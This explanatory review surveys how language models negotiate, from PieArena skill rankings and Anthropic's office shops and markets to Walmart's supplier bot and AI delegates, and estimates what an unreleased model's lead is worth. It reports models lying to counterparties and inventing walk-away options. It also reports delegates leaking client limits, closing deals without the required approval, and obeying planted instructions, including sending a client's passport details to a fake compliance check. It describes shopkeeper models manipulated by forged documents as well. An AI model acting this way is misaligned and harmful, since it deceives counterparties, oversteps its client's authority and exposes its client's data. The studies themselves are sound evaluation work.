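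People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but negotiated differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they requested, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and their offers were often rejected.

People never played against the models, however, so the experiment can't show who would win. The totals measure how much value a whole group created. A model that gives up valuable chips for too little in return still adds to its group's surplus, as long as the recipient values them more than it did. Against a tough human trader, the same generosity would transfer value to the opponent, and Qian and colleagues warn that more extractive counterparts could exploit it. The players also couldn't talk, so the models had no chance to use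 most of the skills they might be good at.

The Bayesian agents' success may not carry over to games with people either. In a bargaining experiment by De Bruyn and Chaudhuri (2025), people easily exploited a purely efficient bot because it was rational. A bot trained both to earn more and to seem human got better economic results. The Bayesian agents played only against opponents who accepted any trade that left them better off, which was exactly the assumption built into the program.

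Newer models are better than older ones at creating value when they negotiate with copies of themselves. Zhu and colleagues found that copies of GPT-5 negotiating a job offer with each other reached 96 percent of the available surplus, compared with 87 percent for pairs of students in the same exercise. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 80 percent without scaffolding.

Shah and colleagues also compared people with models that played only against themselves. Four small OpenAI models each conducted 100 negotiations over the house from the 2023 experiment. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Two of the models settled at a median of $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 between those limits, and the other two settled at $226,300 and $228,500. People had settled midway. Sellers run by three of the four models often revealed their lowest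 acceptable price early, against their instructions.

To study the pace of concessions, Shah and colleagues fitted each side's offers to an S-shaped curve:

offer = d + b × tanh(a × round − c)

Here d is the level around which the offers move, b is half of their total movement, c shifts the timing, and a sets how suddenly they move. The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| rounds. In a negotiation of T rounds, the rigidity index is therefore:

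rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

A negotiator who makes nearly all their concessions in two rounds out of six scores 0.67. People scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers, so they mostly held firm and then conceded in a burst. Models scored between 0.56 and 0.74 as sellers, much like people. As buyers, they scored between 0.01 and 0.39 because they conceded in small, even steps.

By this measure the models were often less rigid than people, but they aimed for the same price whatever their leverage, and a bargainer that does this gives up a lot. Shah and colleagues created six versions of the exercise in which one or both sides had a strong or weak alternative and more or less time pressure. When the models also had details of the house, GPT-4.1-nano's median settlement was at least $233,800 in all six versions, and GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000.

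GPT-5's results against students suggest that negotiating ability improves with better models. Shah and colleagues conclude that it does not, but their evidence is too narrow to support this, since all four models they tested were small and none negotiated against a person.

### Why a model needs a firm floor

In *Haggling with a Bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026), human retailers negotiated supply contracts with suppliers run by language models. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that the model suppliers reproduced many of the patterns seen when people bargain with each other, but behaved stably only after the researchers specified a reservation profit.

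Liang and Xu found a similar weakness in supply negotiations between models. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, despite instructions not to. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the most capable. A current top model that knows its costs should therefore rarely sign a plainly losing contract. In a real company, it is harder to establish the worst terms the company can accept, because they depend on forecasts and alternatives that nobody has written into a prompt.

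### Supplier negotiations in the field

Walmart has far more suppliers than its buyers can negotiate with, so many small ones used to get standard terms without negotiation. In 2021 it tried a chatbot from the software company Pactum on some of them. Remko Van Hoek and colleagues reported in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) that the chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of the suppliers in the pilot, and that Walmart saved an average of 1.5 percent on the spending it covered. Walmart also got more time to pay. Sourcing Sense, a trade blog, gives a later agreement rate of 68 percent and says that 75 percent of suppliers preferred the bot to a person, but the blog is anonymous, which makes it weak support for either figure.

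The pilot is valuable because it involved real suppliers and real stakes, but it is poor evidence of bargaining skill. Walmart has enormous leverage over a small supplier. Outsiders also don't know either side's reservation value, so they can't calculate what share of the surplus the 1.5 percent saving represents. Much of the saving may have come just from asking, because the alternative was often no negotiation. A fair test would have randomly assigned similar suppliers to the chatbot or a human buyer.

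The chatbot also had less freedom than GPT-5 had with the students. An article on HumanProgress describes language models that analyse a company's current and past purchase requests but do not write new contract clauses. The chatbot's main advantage is that it can run 2,000 negotiations at once.

By 2026 this use had spread, mostly to purchases that don't justify a human buyer's time. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses Pactum's agents with thousands of suppliers, and that other vendors manage procurement negotiations for large buyers such as Boeing and BP. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes professionals using the first such systems for non-critical purchases. In June 2026 a vendor told Modern Retail (2026) that its system could negotiate prices, contract terms and promotions with suppliers that retailers had neglected, and advised customers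 to keep a person involved even after they came to trust it. The research firm Gartner predicts that half of all companies will use AI tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. That prediction includes companies that use AI only for limited help, and none of these sources describes a model conducting a billion-dollar deal by itself.

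Online shops have also tried the reverse, with a bot selling and the customer haggling. At the furniture retailer Industry West, 28 percent of shoppers who started a negotiation with a bot called Nibble reached an agreement, but only 3 percent went on to buy, Digital Commerce 360 reported. An agreement rate can greatly overstate how much business a bot brings in. The retailer set the maximum discount. Customers could still do well within such limits: a man who haggled with a bot over a mattress told Fortune (2024) that he was surprised by how easily the price came down.

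### Shopkeepers that customers talked into losses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested a Claude model under looser limits. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had the model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, and the shop lost money. Employees talked it into discount codes and lower prices. It gave some items away and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It also offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It agreed that this made no sense, but was giving discounts again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

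In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the business with better records of customers and costs, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive to enforce financial discipline. The shop expanded to other cities, and it rarely had a week with losses. Anthropic gave more credit to the procedures than to the AI chief executive, which approved far more requests for leniency than it refused. Employees still found ways to trick the system.

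*The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, with dozens of journalists as customers. They persuaded the AI running it to drop its prices to zero, and it gave away a PlayStation that it had bought for "marketing". After Andon Labs installed a newer model with an AI chief executive, the journalists convinced it with forged company documents that the board had suspended the chief executive's powers, and the goods became free again. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

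The shops were not controlled tests. They had no fixed surplus to divide, and many customers were trying to break the system for fun, with little to lose if they failed. Most of the models were also older or weaker than the best available a year later. Still, the shopkeepers faced more realistic pressure than GPT-5 in one way. The students had six rounds with GPT-5, whose instructions stated its payoffs and walk-away value, while the journalists had weeks, could try again after every refusal, and could try to mislead the shopkeeper about its costs, its purpose and who was in charge.

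A counterparty in a large deal would have the time and motive to do the same, in more respectable ways. Its bankers could present a selective set of comparable sales, and its lawyers could assert that a clause is standard. An insider can protect a model by fixing its reservation value in advance, having a person check the facts it relies on, and keeping the authority to sign. These precautions take little effort and do not require a private model.

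## Estimating the lead of an unreleased model over what others can use

A bank, a cloud company or a government department can use the same public AI models as anyone else. If an insider negotiates with one of them using an unreleased model, the advantage depends on how far that model outperforms the best one the counterparty can use. This lead matters more than the comparison between AI and people. It matters even when the counterparty uses no AI, because the insider could have used a public model too, and any gain a public model would have produced doesn't count toward the value of the private one.

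The closest evidence on the private lead comes from contests between released models of unequal ability.

### A market with strong and weak agents

In December 2025, AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Each person then got an agent with custom instructions and $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals over Slack without further human input. Afterwards, people exchanged the actual goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

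Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, then the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants did not know which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey.

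The best estimates of the price effect compare the same item across markets. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought one for $2.45 less (p = 0.030 and 0.015). These differences are substantial given a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05. In one market a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and in another an Opus agent sold it to the same person for $65. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, in a market where the average person took part in five or six.

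One published comparison probably overstates the gap. Opus sold to Haiku at an average price of $24.18 and to Opus at $18.63. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the effect of the buyer's model that Anthropic found when it compared like with like, presumably because the two sets of deals involved different goods. The like-for-like estimates may also be somewhat high, since they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

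It would also be a mistake to apply the percentages to the price of a company. A negotiator's skill affects how the parties split the surplus, which is probably a much smaller part of the price for a company than for an unwanted bike. An extra $2.68 is 13 percent of the mean price, and 13 percent of a $120m sale would be $16m. If the surplus on a typical item was about $20, as large as the price itself, $2.68 is also 13 percent of the surplus. Applied to the $40m surplus in the founder's example, that is about $5m. The true surplus in Project Deal is unknown, so this estimate gives only the order of magnitude.

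The choice of model seemed to matter more than what people told it to do. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect was not statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the instructions, so people who asked for aggression may have differed from the others in ways that hid its effect. Two other studies conflict with this result. In the strategy game by O'Neill and colleagues, telling models to bargain harder raised their win rate, and Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), which Anthropic cites, found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform.

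Participants did not notice the difference in quality. On a scale where 4 is perfectly fair, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel in which employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. Agents traded the books after a five-minute chat with each owner about their reading tastes. Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison because the researchers themselves changed the instructions.

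Project Swap also shows a limit on what a better model can do. Participants had ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The agents traded well, and the markets fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about what people wanted. An insider who briefs a private model badly could lose more by doing so than the model's extra ability gains.

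Anthropic's finding that stronger models get better terms agrees with a 2025 study of model size by Zhu, Sun, Nian and three others, a different team from the one that wrote *PieArena*. But Anthropic compared Opus, its best model, with Haiku, its smallest, and a counterparty with a billion dollars at stake would be unlikely to choose the smallest.

### Turning a difference in skill into a share

*PieArena* allows a closer estimate, because the surplus in its exercises is known. Zhu and colleagues had 13 models play three exercises: haggling over a contractor's price, negotiating a job offer, and licensing an invention. Every model played every other model six times in each role of each exercise, for a total of about 2,800 negotiations without scaffolding. They ran as many again with scaffolding.

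The licensing exercise resembles many technology deals. A firm buys the rights to an invention that needs regulatory approval, and the inventor is much more confident of approval than the firm is. Suppose the inventor puts the chance at 70 percent and the firm puts it at 20 percent. A $10m bonus on approval is then worth $7m to the inventor and costs the firm an expected $2m. A negotiator who notices this disagreement can move money from the upfront payment to the bonus and make both sides better off by their own estimates.

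To rank the models, Zhu and colleagues gave each one a skill score and fitted the scores to the shares of the surplus that the models won:

expected share of side 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = skill of side 1 − skill of side 2 + first-speaker effect + role effect

With equal skill and no other effects, z is 0 and each side's expected share is 50 percent. A skill difference of 0.4 raises the better model's expected share to 60 percent, and a difference of 1 raises it to 73 percent. Near an even split, each 0.1 of skill adds about 2.5 percentage points. The correction for roles matters because the favoured role in the contractor exercise was worth 0.48, more than the difference in skill between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released four months earlier.

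Under the formula, the private lead also matters against a person without AI. GPT-5's 60.3 percent share against business students corresponds to a skill difference of 0.42. A private model 0.2 better than GPT-5 would take 65 percent from the same students, about 5 points more than GPT-5 did. Against a counterparty using GPT-5, the private model would take 55 percent, also 5 points more than the insider would get by using GPT-5.

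These shares are averages, and an insider usually negotiates a given deal only once. According to the fitted model, an AI with an expected share of 60 percent still gets less than half in about one price negotiation in five. In the job-offer exercise, where results varied far more, it gets less than half in over a third of cases. An investor or a board that watched a single negotiation could not tell from its outcome which side had the better AI.

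### Newer models did not always bargain better

GPT-5 was clearly the best at haggling over a price. The skill scores imply that, without scaffolding, it would take 58 percent of the surplus against the runner-up, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 69 percent against Claude Opus 4.5, and 73 percent against Baidu's ERNIE 4.5.

The models ranked differently when the deal had several terms. Opus 4.5, which came eleventh of the 13 models in price haggling, came first in the job-offer and licensing exercises combined, and would get a 54 to 46 split against GPT-5. The models were also closer together. Leaving out OpenAI's small o4-mini, which did much worse than the rest, the best model would get only a 59 to 41 split against the worst.

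These scores let us estimate what a private lead would have been worth in 2025. Suppose an insider at each company had used its next model to negotiate just before its release, and the counterparty had used the best negotiator among the tested models already public at the start of the release month. The table gives the share the insider would have expected, calculated from the skill scores without scaffolding and excluding any advantage from the role or from speaking first.

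| Insider's model and its 2025 release | Share when only price is open | Counterparty's model | Share when several terms are open | Counterparty's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July | 49% | GPT-4.1 | 48% | Grok 3 |
| GPT-5, August | 61% | GPT-4.1 | 49% | Grok 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September | 29% | GPT-5 | 46% | Grok 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November | 39% | GPT-5 | 47% | Grok 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, November | 42% | GPT-5 | 52% | Grok 3 |
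| Claude Opus 4.5, November | 31% | GPT-5 | 53% | Grok 3 |
| GPT-5.2, December | 41% | GPT-5 | 45% | Claude Opus 4.5 |

Of the seven models, only GPT-5 would have given its insider a clear advantage, and only in deals where price was the sole issue. The skill estimates are uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, so the figures of 52 and 53 percent for deals with several terms are hard to distinguish from an even split.

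An insider doesn't have to use the private model. Someone at OpenAI who tested GPT-5.2 in the autumn of 2025 and found that it haggled worse than GPT-5 could have kept using GPT-5. Raising every share below 50 percent to 50 for this reason makes the average gain across the seven models about 1.5 points on price and 0.7 points on deals with several terms. In the founder's sale, 1.5 points of the surplus is worth $0.6m, while GPT-5's advantage of nearly 11 points would have been worth $4.2m.

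The calculation slightly understates the insider's advantage because it assumes the counterparty always picks the right public model, which it could have known only with hindsight. But the result changes little if the counterparty uses GPT-5 for everything from September onwards. The best private model then gets 54 percent of the surplus in deals with several terms. The pool of 13 also left out several good public models from 2025 that a counterparty could have used.

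A newer and generally more capable model may do no better, partly because bargaining depends on more than calculation. GPT-5.2 worked out its payoffs correctly every time and Grok 3 in only 15 percent of cases, yet Grok 3 scored slightly higher in deals with several terms. Across those deals, Zhu and colleagues found no link between a side's advantage in accuracy and its share of the surplus. Small differences in training may also affect how firmly a model opens and how soon it concedes, and companies make training choices for many reasons besides bargaining.

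All of this describes models from 2025, and the typical improvement from one release to the next may have grown since. Yale University has announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. It says the analysis gives "some of the clearest answers yet" about which model wins and why, but the announcement named neither the models nor the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

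### How far scaffolding closes the gap

A counterparty can also improve the public model it already has. Zhu and colleagues have published the prompts for their scaffolding, so a competent programmer could copy it very quickly.

Scaffolding helped weaker models most. When copies of the same model negotiated a job offer with each other, scaffolding raised the share of the available surplus they captured from 80 to 90 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 85 to 96 percent for Grok 3. GPT-5 rose only from 96 to 97 percent, which could be chance. In a further test of 12 models, three improved significantly when they only kept track of the negotiation, and six did when they also planned.

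When both sides had scaffolding, Grok 3 came first in deals with several terms, just ahead of GPT-5. Grok 3 was released in February 2025, six months before GPT-5, so a counterparty with an older model and two good prompts could have done about as well as an insider with early access to GPT-5. In price haggling, GPT-5's expected share against the best model already public falls from 61 to 55 percent when both sides have scaffolding.

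Scaffolding does not help every model in every deal. With it, ERNIE 4.5 did much better in deals with several terms but fell even further behind in price haggling. Some models also made more arithmetic errors, perhaps because the summaries and plans gave them more information to process. Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations were right 80 percent of the time without scaffolding and 57 percent with it. A counterparty could avoid that problem by checking the figures in a spreadsheet.

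### Lying, reputation and warmth

If stronger models won mainly by lying, their lead would be worth much less to a company that has to sign contracts and deal with the same partners again. Zhu and colleagues had an AI judge count the lies in each negotiation and rate each side's reputation. The judge did not know which model it was reading. Without scaffolding, the lie rate was about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 23 percent for GPT-5 and 11 percent for Grok 4.

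Most models lied more when price was the only term being negotiated. Sonnet 4.5's lying rate rose from 23 percent in deals with several terms to 50 percent in price-only deals, and o4-mini's rose from 6 to 47 percent. A contractor's claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check, and when price is the only issue, the contractor has little else to argue with.

Across 3,270 completed deals with several terms, a side that lied one standard deviation more than its opponent got about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. That would be worth about $0.7m in the founder's sale, which is small next to the risk of a fraud claim. The link may not be causal, since a model that presses hard for better terms may also exaggerate more. GPT-5 won the largest average share with a moderate lie rate, so a strong negotiator does not have to be the most dishonest one.

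By contrast, a side whose reputation was one standard deviation better than its opponent's got about 1.8 points less. The comparison controls for which models were negotiating, so it suggests that the same model made a worse impression when it took more. But GPT-5 had both the largest share and one of the best reputations of all 13 models, so good negotiators aren't always disliked.

MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents achieved better outcomes when they bargained with other agents in an international competition at MIT, which seems at first to contradict the reputation result. One possible explanation is that the reputation result covers only completed deals, so it leaves out any benefit that warmth brings by keeping talks from collapsing. For example, a warm negotiator that takes 50 percent of the surplus and closes 95 percent of its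 deals earns more on average than a cold one that takes 53 percent and closes 85 percent.

If a deal might not close, a friendlier manner could be worth more than a small gain in skill, though an insider may be tempted to tell a private model to press for every dollar. The counterparty can ask its public model to be friendly too.

### How long the lead lasts, and against whom

The lead over a given counterparty begins when insiders can use a new model and ends when that counterparty can use something as good from any company. The insider's own company therefore doesn't fully control how long the lead lasts. It can delay a release, but a competitor may release a better negotiator in the meantime, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

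The release dates in the table roughly indicate how long a lead might last. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2 in December, and xAI's main releases were four or five months apart. If insiders get each model a few weeks or months early, they will usually be one release ahead of the public. A large financing or a computing contract can easily take longer than that head start to negotiate, so the counterparty may get an equivalent model before the talks end. An insider would therefore do best to use the private model early, for choosing partners and setting the first offer.

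Many companies also give selected customers and partners access to a model before its general release, and these may be the same organisations the company bargains with. A cloud supplier or government testing body with early access faces little or no lead, while a smaller investor or outside board member may face all of it. A single estimate of the lead would therefore not fit every deal.

Some counterparties will hesitate to use the best public model because of who owns it. An investor negotiating with OpenAI may not want to type its reservation value into ChatGPT. It could use a rival company's model instead, and would lose little by doing so if that model negotiates about as well. If it insists on keeping everything on its own computers, it needs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but these often lag behind the best closed models.

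The contests with ERNIE 4.5, which Baidu has released for download, suggest how much a counterparty might lose through that caution. GPT-5 would take 73 percent of the surplus from ERNIE in price haggling, but only 55 percent in deals with several terms, or 57 percent if both models had scaffolding. These figures probably overstate the loss to a careful counterparty, because better open-weight models than ERNIE were available in 2025. They also suggest that a private model helps an insider most against a cautious counterparty when they are haggling over a single number.

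### Choosing a gap that resembles the private lead

The gap between Opus and Haiku in Project Deal is larger than the lead a private model would have in most serious deals, because it compares one company's biggest and smallest models at one time rather than the newest model and the next newest. If the typical surplus was about as large as the price, Opus would have taken around 63 percent of it from Haiku. That figure is reasonable for a deal in which the other side uses a cheap procurement bot or a free chatbot. The supply negotiations by Liang and Xu also support treating weak opponents separately, since only the least capable models often signed losing contracts.

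The step from one leading model to the next is a better match. An insider who is one release ahead might plan on 50 to 55 percent of the surplus against a counterparty that uses a good public model with scaffolding. An unusually strong negotiator facing a poorly equipped one might get about 60 percent. In the founder's sale, 55 percent is worth $2m more than an even split. The low end of the range is more likely, because six of the seven models in the table showed no clear advantage.

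Those numbers could be too low if the unreleased model is a much bigger advance than the releases of 2025. To take 90 percent of the surplus from an equally well-placed opponent, a model would need a skill advantage of 2.2, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models in the price exercise. These contests don't rule out an advantage that large, but it would require a far bigger change than any measured in them.

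The exercises may also understate a stronger model's advantage. A negotiation with six rounds and about a page of instructions gives such a model little to work with. In a real deal it could read thousands of pages of contracts and filings, estimate the counterparty's costs, or find another bidder, and general ability may matter more for that work than for haggling. The exercises also leave little room for improvement. GPT-5 with scaffolding reached 97 percent of the available surplus, so a model that is much better at finding trades could score only slightly higher.

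Finally, the contests compared models that companies had trained for general use. An AI company could train an unreleased model specifically to negotiate, for example by having it play thousands of simulated deals against the best public models and rewarding it for its share of the surplus. But Meta's self-trained Diplomacy program did badly against human players. A private negotiator trained only against other AI models might likewise do well against a counterparty's chatbot but misjudge the person who decides whether to sign.

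## Whether the model negotiates itself or advises a person

GPT-5's 60.3 percent share against business students came from a delegate, an AI that negotiated by itself, and so did every share in the contests between models. When a company raises a billion dollars, people do nearly all of the talking, and neither side expects to negotiate with software. The results therefore apply only indirectly to an insider who does the talking in person.

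### Where the model can sit

Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt sort AI's possible roles in a negotiation by position, according to MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table*. An AI can sit in front of a person as their agent, beside or behind them as support, or between the parties.

An insider could use a private model as a delegate, an adviser, a coach or an analyst. A delegate writes the messages and makes the offers. An adviser suggests moves during the talks, and a person decides whether to make them. A coach helps a person prepare for the talks, for example by playing the investor in a rehearsal. An analyst reads the other side's drafts and looks for risks and possible trades.

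AI tools that help a person negotiate contracts are already publicly available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) describes an Anthropic legal plugin that can review contracts, flag risks and automate parts of contract negotiation. The other side's lawyers can use it too, so a private model's value as an adviser is limited to what it finds that their tool would miss.

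### What people do with good advice

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared an AI delegate with an AI adviser and an AI coach, using the chip-trading game from Qian and colleagues' experiment. The 243 participants played in groups of three, and each group played three games, one with each assistant. The adviser proposed a move that the player could edit. The coach criticised a move that the player had drafted. The delegate moved for the player, who could not veto the move. All three assistants ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with scaffolding.

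Everyone in a group had the same mode available, chose each turn whether to use it, and could not see whether the others did. For comparison, groups without AI in the earlier experiment captured 53.7% of the largest possible surplus.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share of the possible surplus | 0.543 | 0.563 | 0.621 |
| Players who preferred this mode | 44% | 15% | 19% |
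| Proposals made with AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Surplus per accepted trade, offer made with AI | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
| Surplus per accepted trade, offer made without AI | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

Players liked the adviser best, often because it left them in control, and 21 percent wanted no AI. But the delegate was the only mode with evidence of a gain, and that evidence is weak. Its p-value was 0.033 before correcting for testing three modes and 0.10 after. Luck may have raised the scores of groups with a delegate, because they beat the 0.595 that groups made up entirely of copies of the model scored in simulations, even though players still made half of the proposals by hand.

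At face value, the adviser produced 7 percent of the delegate's gain over the baseline, and the coach produced 31 percent. Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the shortfall to people editing or ignoring good suggestions, which they call a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 percent of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. In coach mode, players stuck to their first decision to accept or reject an offer 96 percent of the time.

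The editing seems to have reduced surplus very little, since offers made with the adviser created almost as much surplus as the delegate's. Not asking for help reduced it more. If every accepted offer in the adviser games had been as good as the assisted ones, surplus per trade would have been about 9 percent higher, or less than that if players asked for help mainly when a good trade was easy to find. Overriding the AI can't explain most of the delegate's remaining lead per trade, which came from unusually good offers that people in the delegate games wrote by themselves.

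The time limit also made advice harder to use. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the model took up more than ten of them. An insider with a week to answer a term sheet has time to ask the model for its reasons before rejecting a suggestion.

The experiment also focuses on the gains of whole groups, while an insider cares about their own. The delegate's instructions were to get as much as possible for its player, but players who made no proposals through it got slightly more of the possible surplus than those who did (0.218 each, against 0.201). Better traders may have been more likely to refuse help, but the results show no sign that a delegate gained at other players' expense.

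People can also welcome advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, and neither an AI's advice nor a person's changed how much they chose to give. But donating is a matter of personal values, and an executive may be more willing to take advice on a price.

### When only one side has help

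An experiment by Yadvinder Singh Rana comes closer to the insider's situation. In it, 120 experienced negotiators took part in simulated business deals, and in some of these only one side had a language model. Buyers who had the only model gained 48.2 percent more than their counterparts, and sellers who had the only model gained 40.6 percent more. When both sides had a model, joint gains were 84.4 percent higher than when neither did.

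If "counterparts" means the people across the table, the first two figures amount to only 60 percent of the surplus for buyers and 58 percent for sellers. For example, a buyer who gains $1.482 for every dollar the seller gains gets 1.482 / 2.482 of the surplus. Both shares are close to what GPT-5 took from students when it negotiated on its own. A 58 percent share in the founder's sale would mean a price of about $123m.

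The joint gain is harder to believe. Pairs without AI would have found at most 54 percent of the possible joint gain (1 / 1.844), even if pairs with two models found all of it. Business students without AI reached 87 percent in the job-offer exercise, so either Rana's simulation was much harder or its negotiators without AI did badly. The sample was also small, with only 15 pairs in each of the four conditions if the 120 people were split evenly.

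The negotiators used the model mostly before the talks. They had two and a half hours of training in how to use it and an hour to prepare, when they could rehearse against it and anticipate objections. During the 35-minute negotiation they could consult it once, for three minutes. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about coaching, and some of the benefit may come from the training if the unassisted side had nothing similar. The headline figures come only from a summary that omits the payoffs and margins of error needed to check them, so they deserve less weight than the *PieArena* results. They also compare negotiators who had a model with negotiators who had none, so they provide little evidence about a private model's advantage over a public one.

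*AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) may provide firmer evidence. This registered trial, led by a researcher at Hunan University, randomly assigns 2,000 contacts between buyers and real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, to four conditions. The registry entry lists it as ongoing, with no results.

Advice can also make a deal harder to reach. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that AI gives their clients unrealistic expectations and makes them second-guess their counsel. If an adviser persuaded the founder that her company should fetch $135m, she might turn down $125m from the only serious buyer.

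### Gains that need a trusted go-between

AI can also add value by helping both sides of a negotiation. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people bargain over a fictional web domain. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised agreement, which took effect only if both accepted.

A buyer with an urgent deadline has good reason to hide it until the price is fixed, because the seller could use it to push the price up. Afterwards, the seller can no longer do that and the buyer can veto any change, so telling a go-between about the deadline is safer.

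Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. Satisfaction with the final deal averaged 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 among pairs who kept their original agreements. The proposals kept the original price in 73 of the 75 cases and added terms such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. Earlier software did much worse. In one study of Inspire, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it.

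Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction but did not score the deals, so some of the effect may come from the extra attention. The proposals may also have been fairly easy to accept. In the founder's sale, closing a month early costs the buyer $2m, so a go-between would have to cut the price by at least that much for the buyer to agree. A go-between whose proposals rarely change the price would miss this trade unless the proposals could compensate the buyer in some other way.

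An insider's private model is badly suited to being a go-between, because an investor has little reason to confide its deadline to a system that the company across the table controls. The experiment used GPT-4.1, a public model that was already nine months old, so confidentiality and neutrality probably mattered more than exceptional ability. The two sides could hire a go-between that neither controls, and both would benefit.

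### What a delegate can give away

A model that negotiates for a client needs to know the client's limit, and it may reveal that limit to the other side. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated consumer disputes and sales. Each model had a limit, private facts about its client, and a range of offers that it could accept only with the client's approval.

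Depending on the model, delegates stated the limit to the other side in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations. In 2 to 23 percent, they made an agreement or shared a document without the required approval. When the counterparty's messages contained planted instructions, delegates obeyed them in 5 to 57 percent of cases. One model responded to a fake "compliance check" by sending its client's passport number and home address. Across all models, 48 percent of agreements broke at least one duty to the client.

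To put a price on a leak, Liu measured each deal as:

normalised surplus = (value of the deal − client's limit) / (best achievable value − client's limit)

Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the first message from each of two small models. A deal at the limit scores 0, and the best deal a faithful agent could get scores 1. Among negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the added sentence, and in which the model had not already leaked the limit, the sentence lowered the score by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other. A simple rule-based agent's score fell from 0.70 to 0.

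Suppose the best price the founder could hope for is $130m, which is $30m above her limit. If a leak of her limit loses her 0.3 of that gap, it costs her $9m. If a private delegate's skill is worth $2m to her, leaking her limit in more than about 22 percent of deals would wipe out that gain. Ten of Liu's 17 models leaked more often than that.

This estimate is pessimistic. Liu's scripted counterparty responds to a leak by offering exactly the limit and refusing to move, while many real opponents would miss the leak or doubt the number. The test also left out the strongest closed models, and the open model that leaked least, a version of Google's Gemma 4, did so in only 2 percent of negotiations. But an investment bank's negotiators would know how to use a leaked limit, and one leak is enough to spoil a one-time deal.

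In a test with one model, a software check on binding steps stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not prevent leaks. The founder could protect her real floor of $100m by telling the delegate it is $110m, but she would then lose any deal between those two prices unless she stepped in.

Another risk is that the model makes false statements, which can lead to fraud claims. Shah and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini invented a walk-away option in 7 percent of its negotiations over a house, compared with 3 percent for people. It is also unsettled who is responsible for a deal an agent makes. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* lists three candidates: the organisation that deploys the agent, the AI's provider and the person who wrote its instructions. An AI company using its own model is both deployer and provider, and the insider may be the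 person who wrote the instructions.

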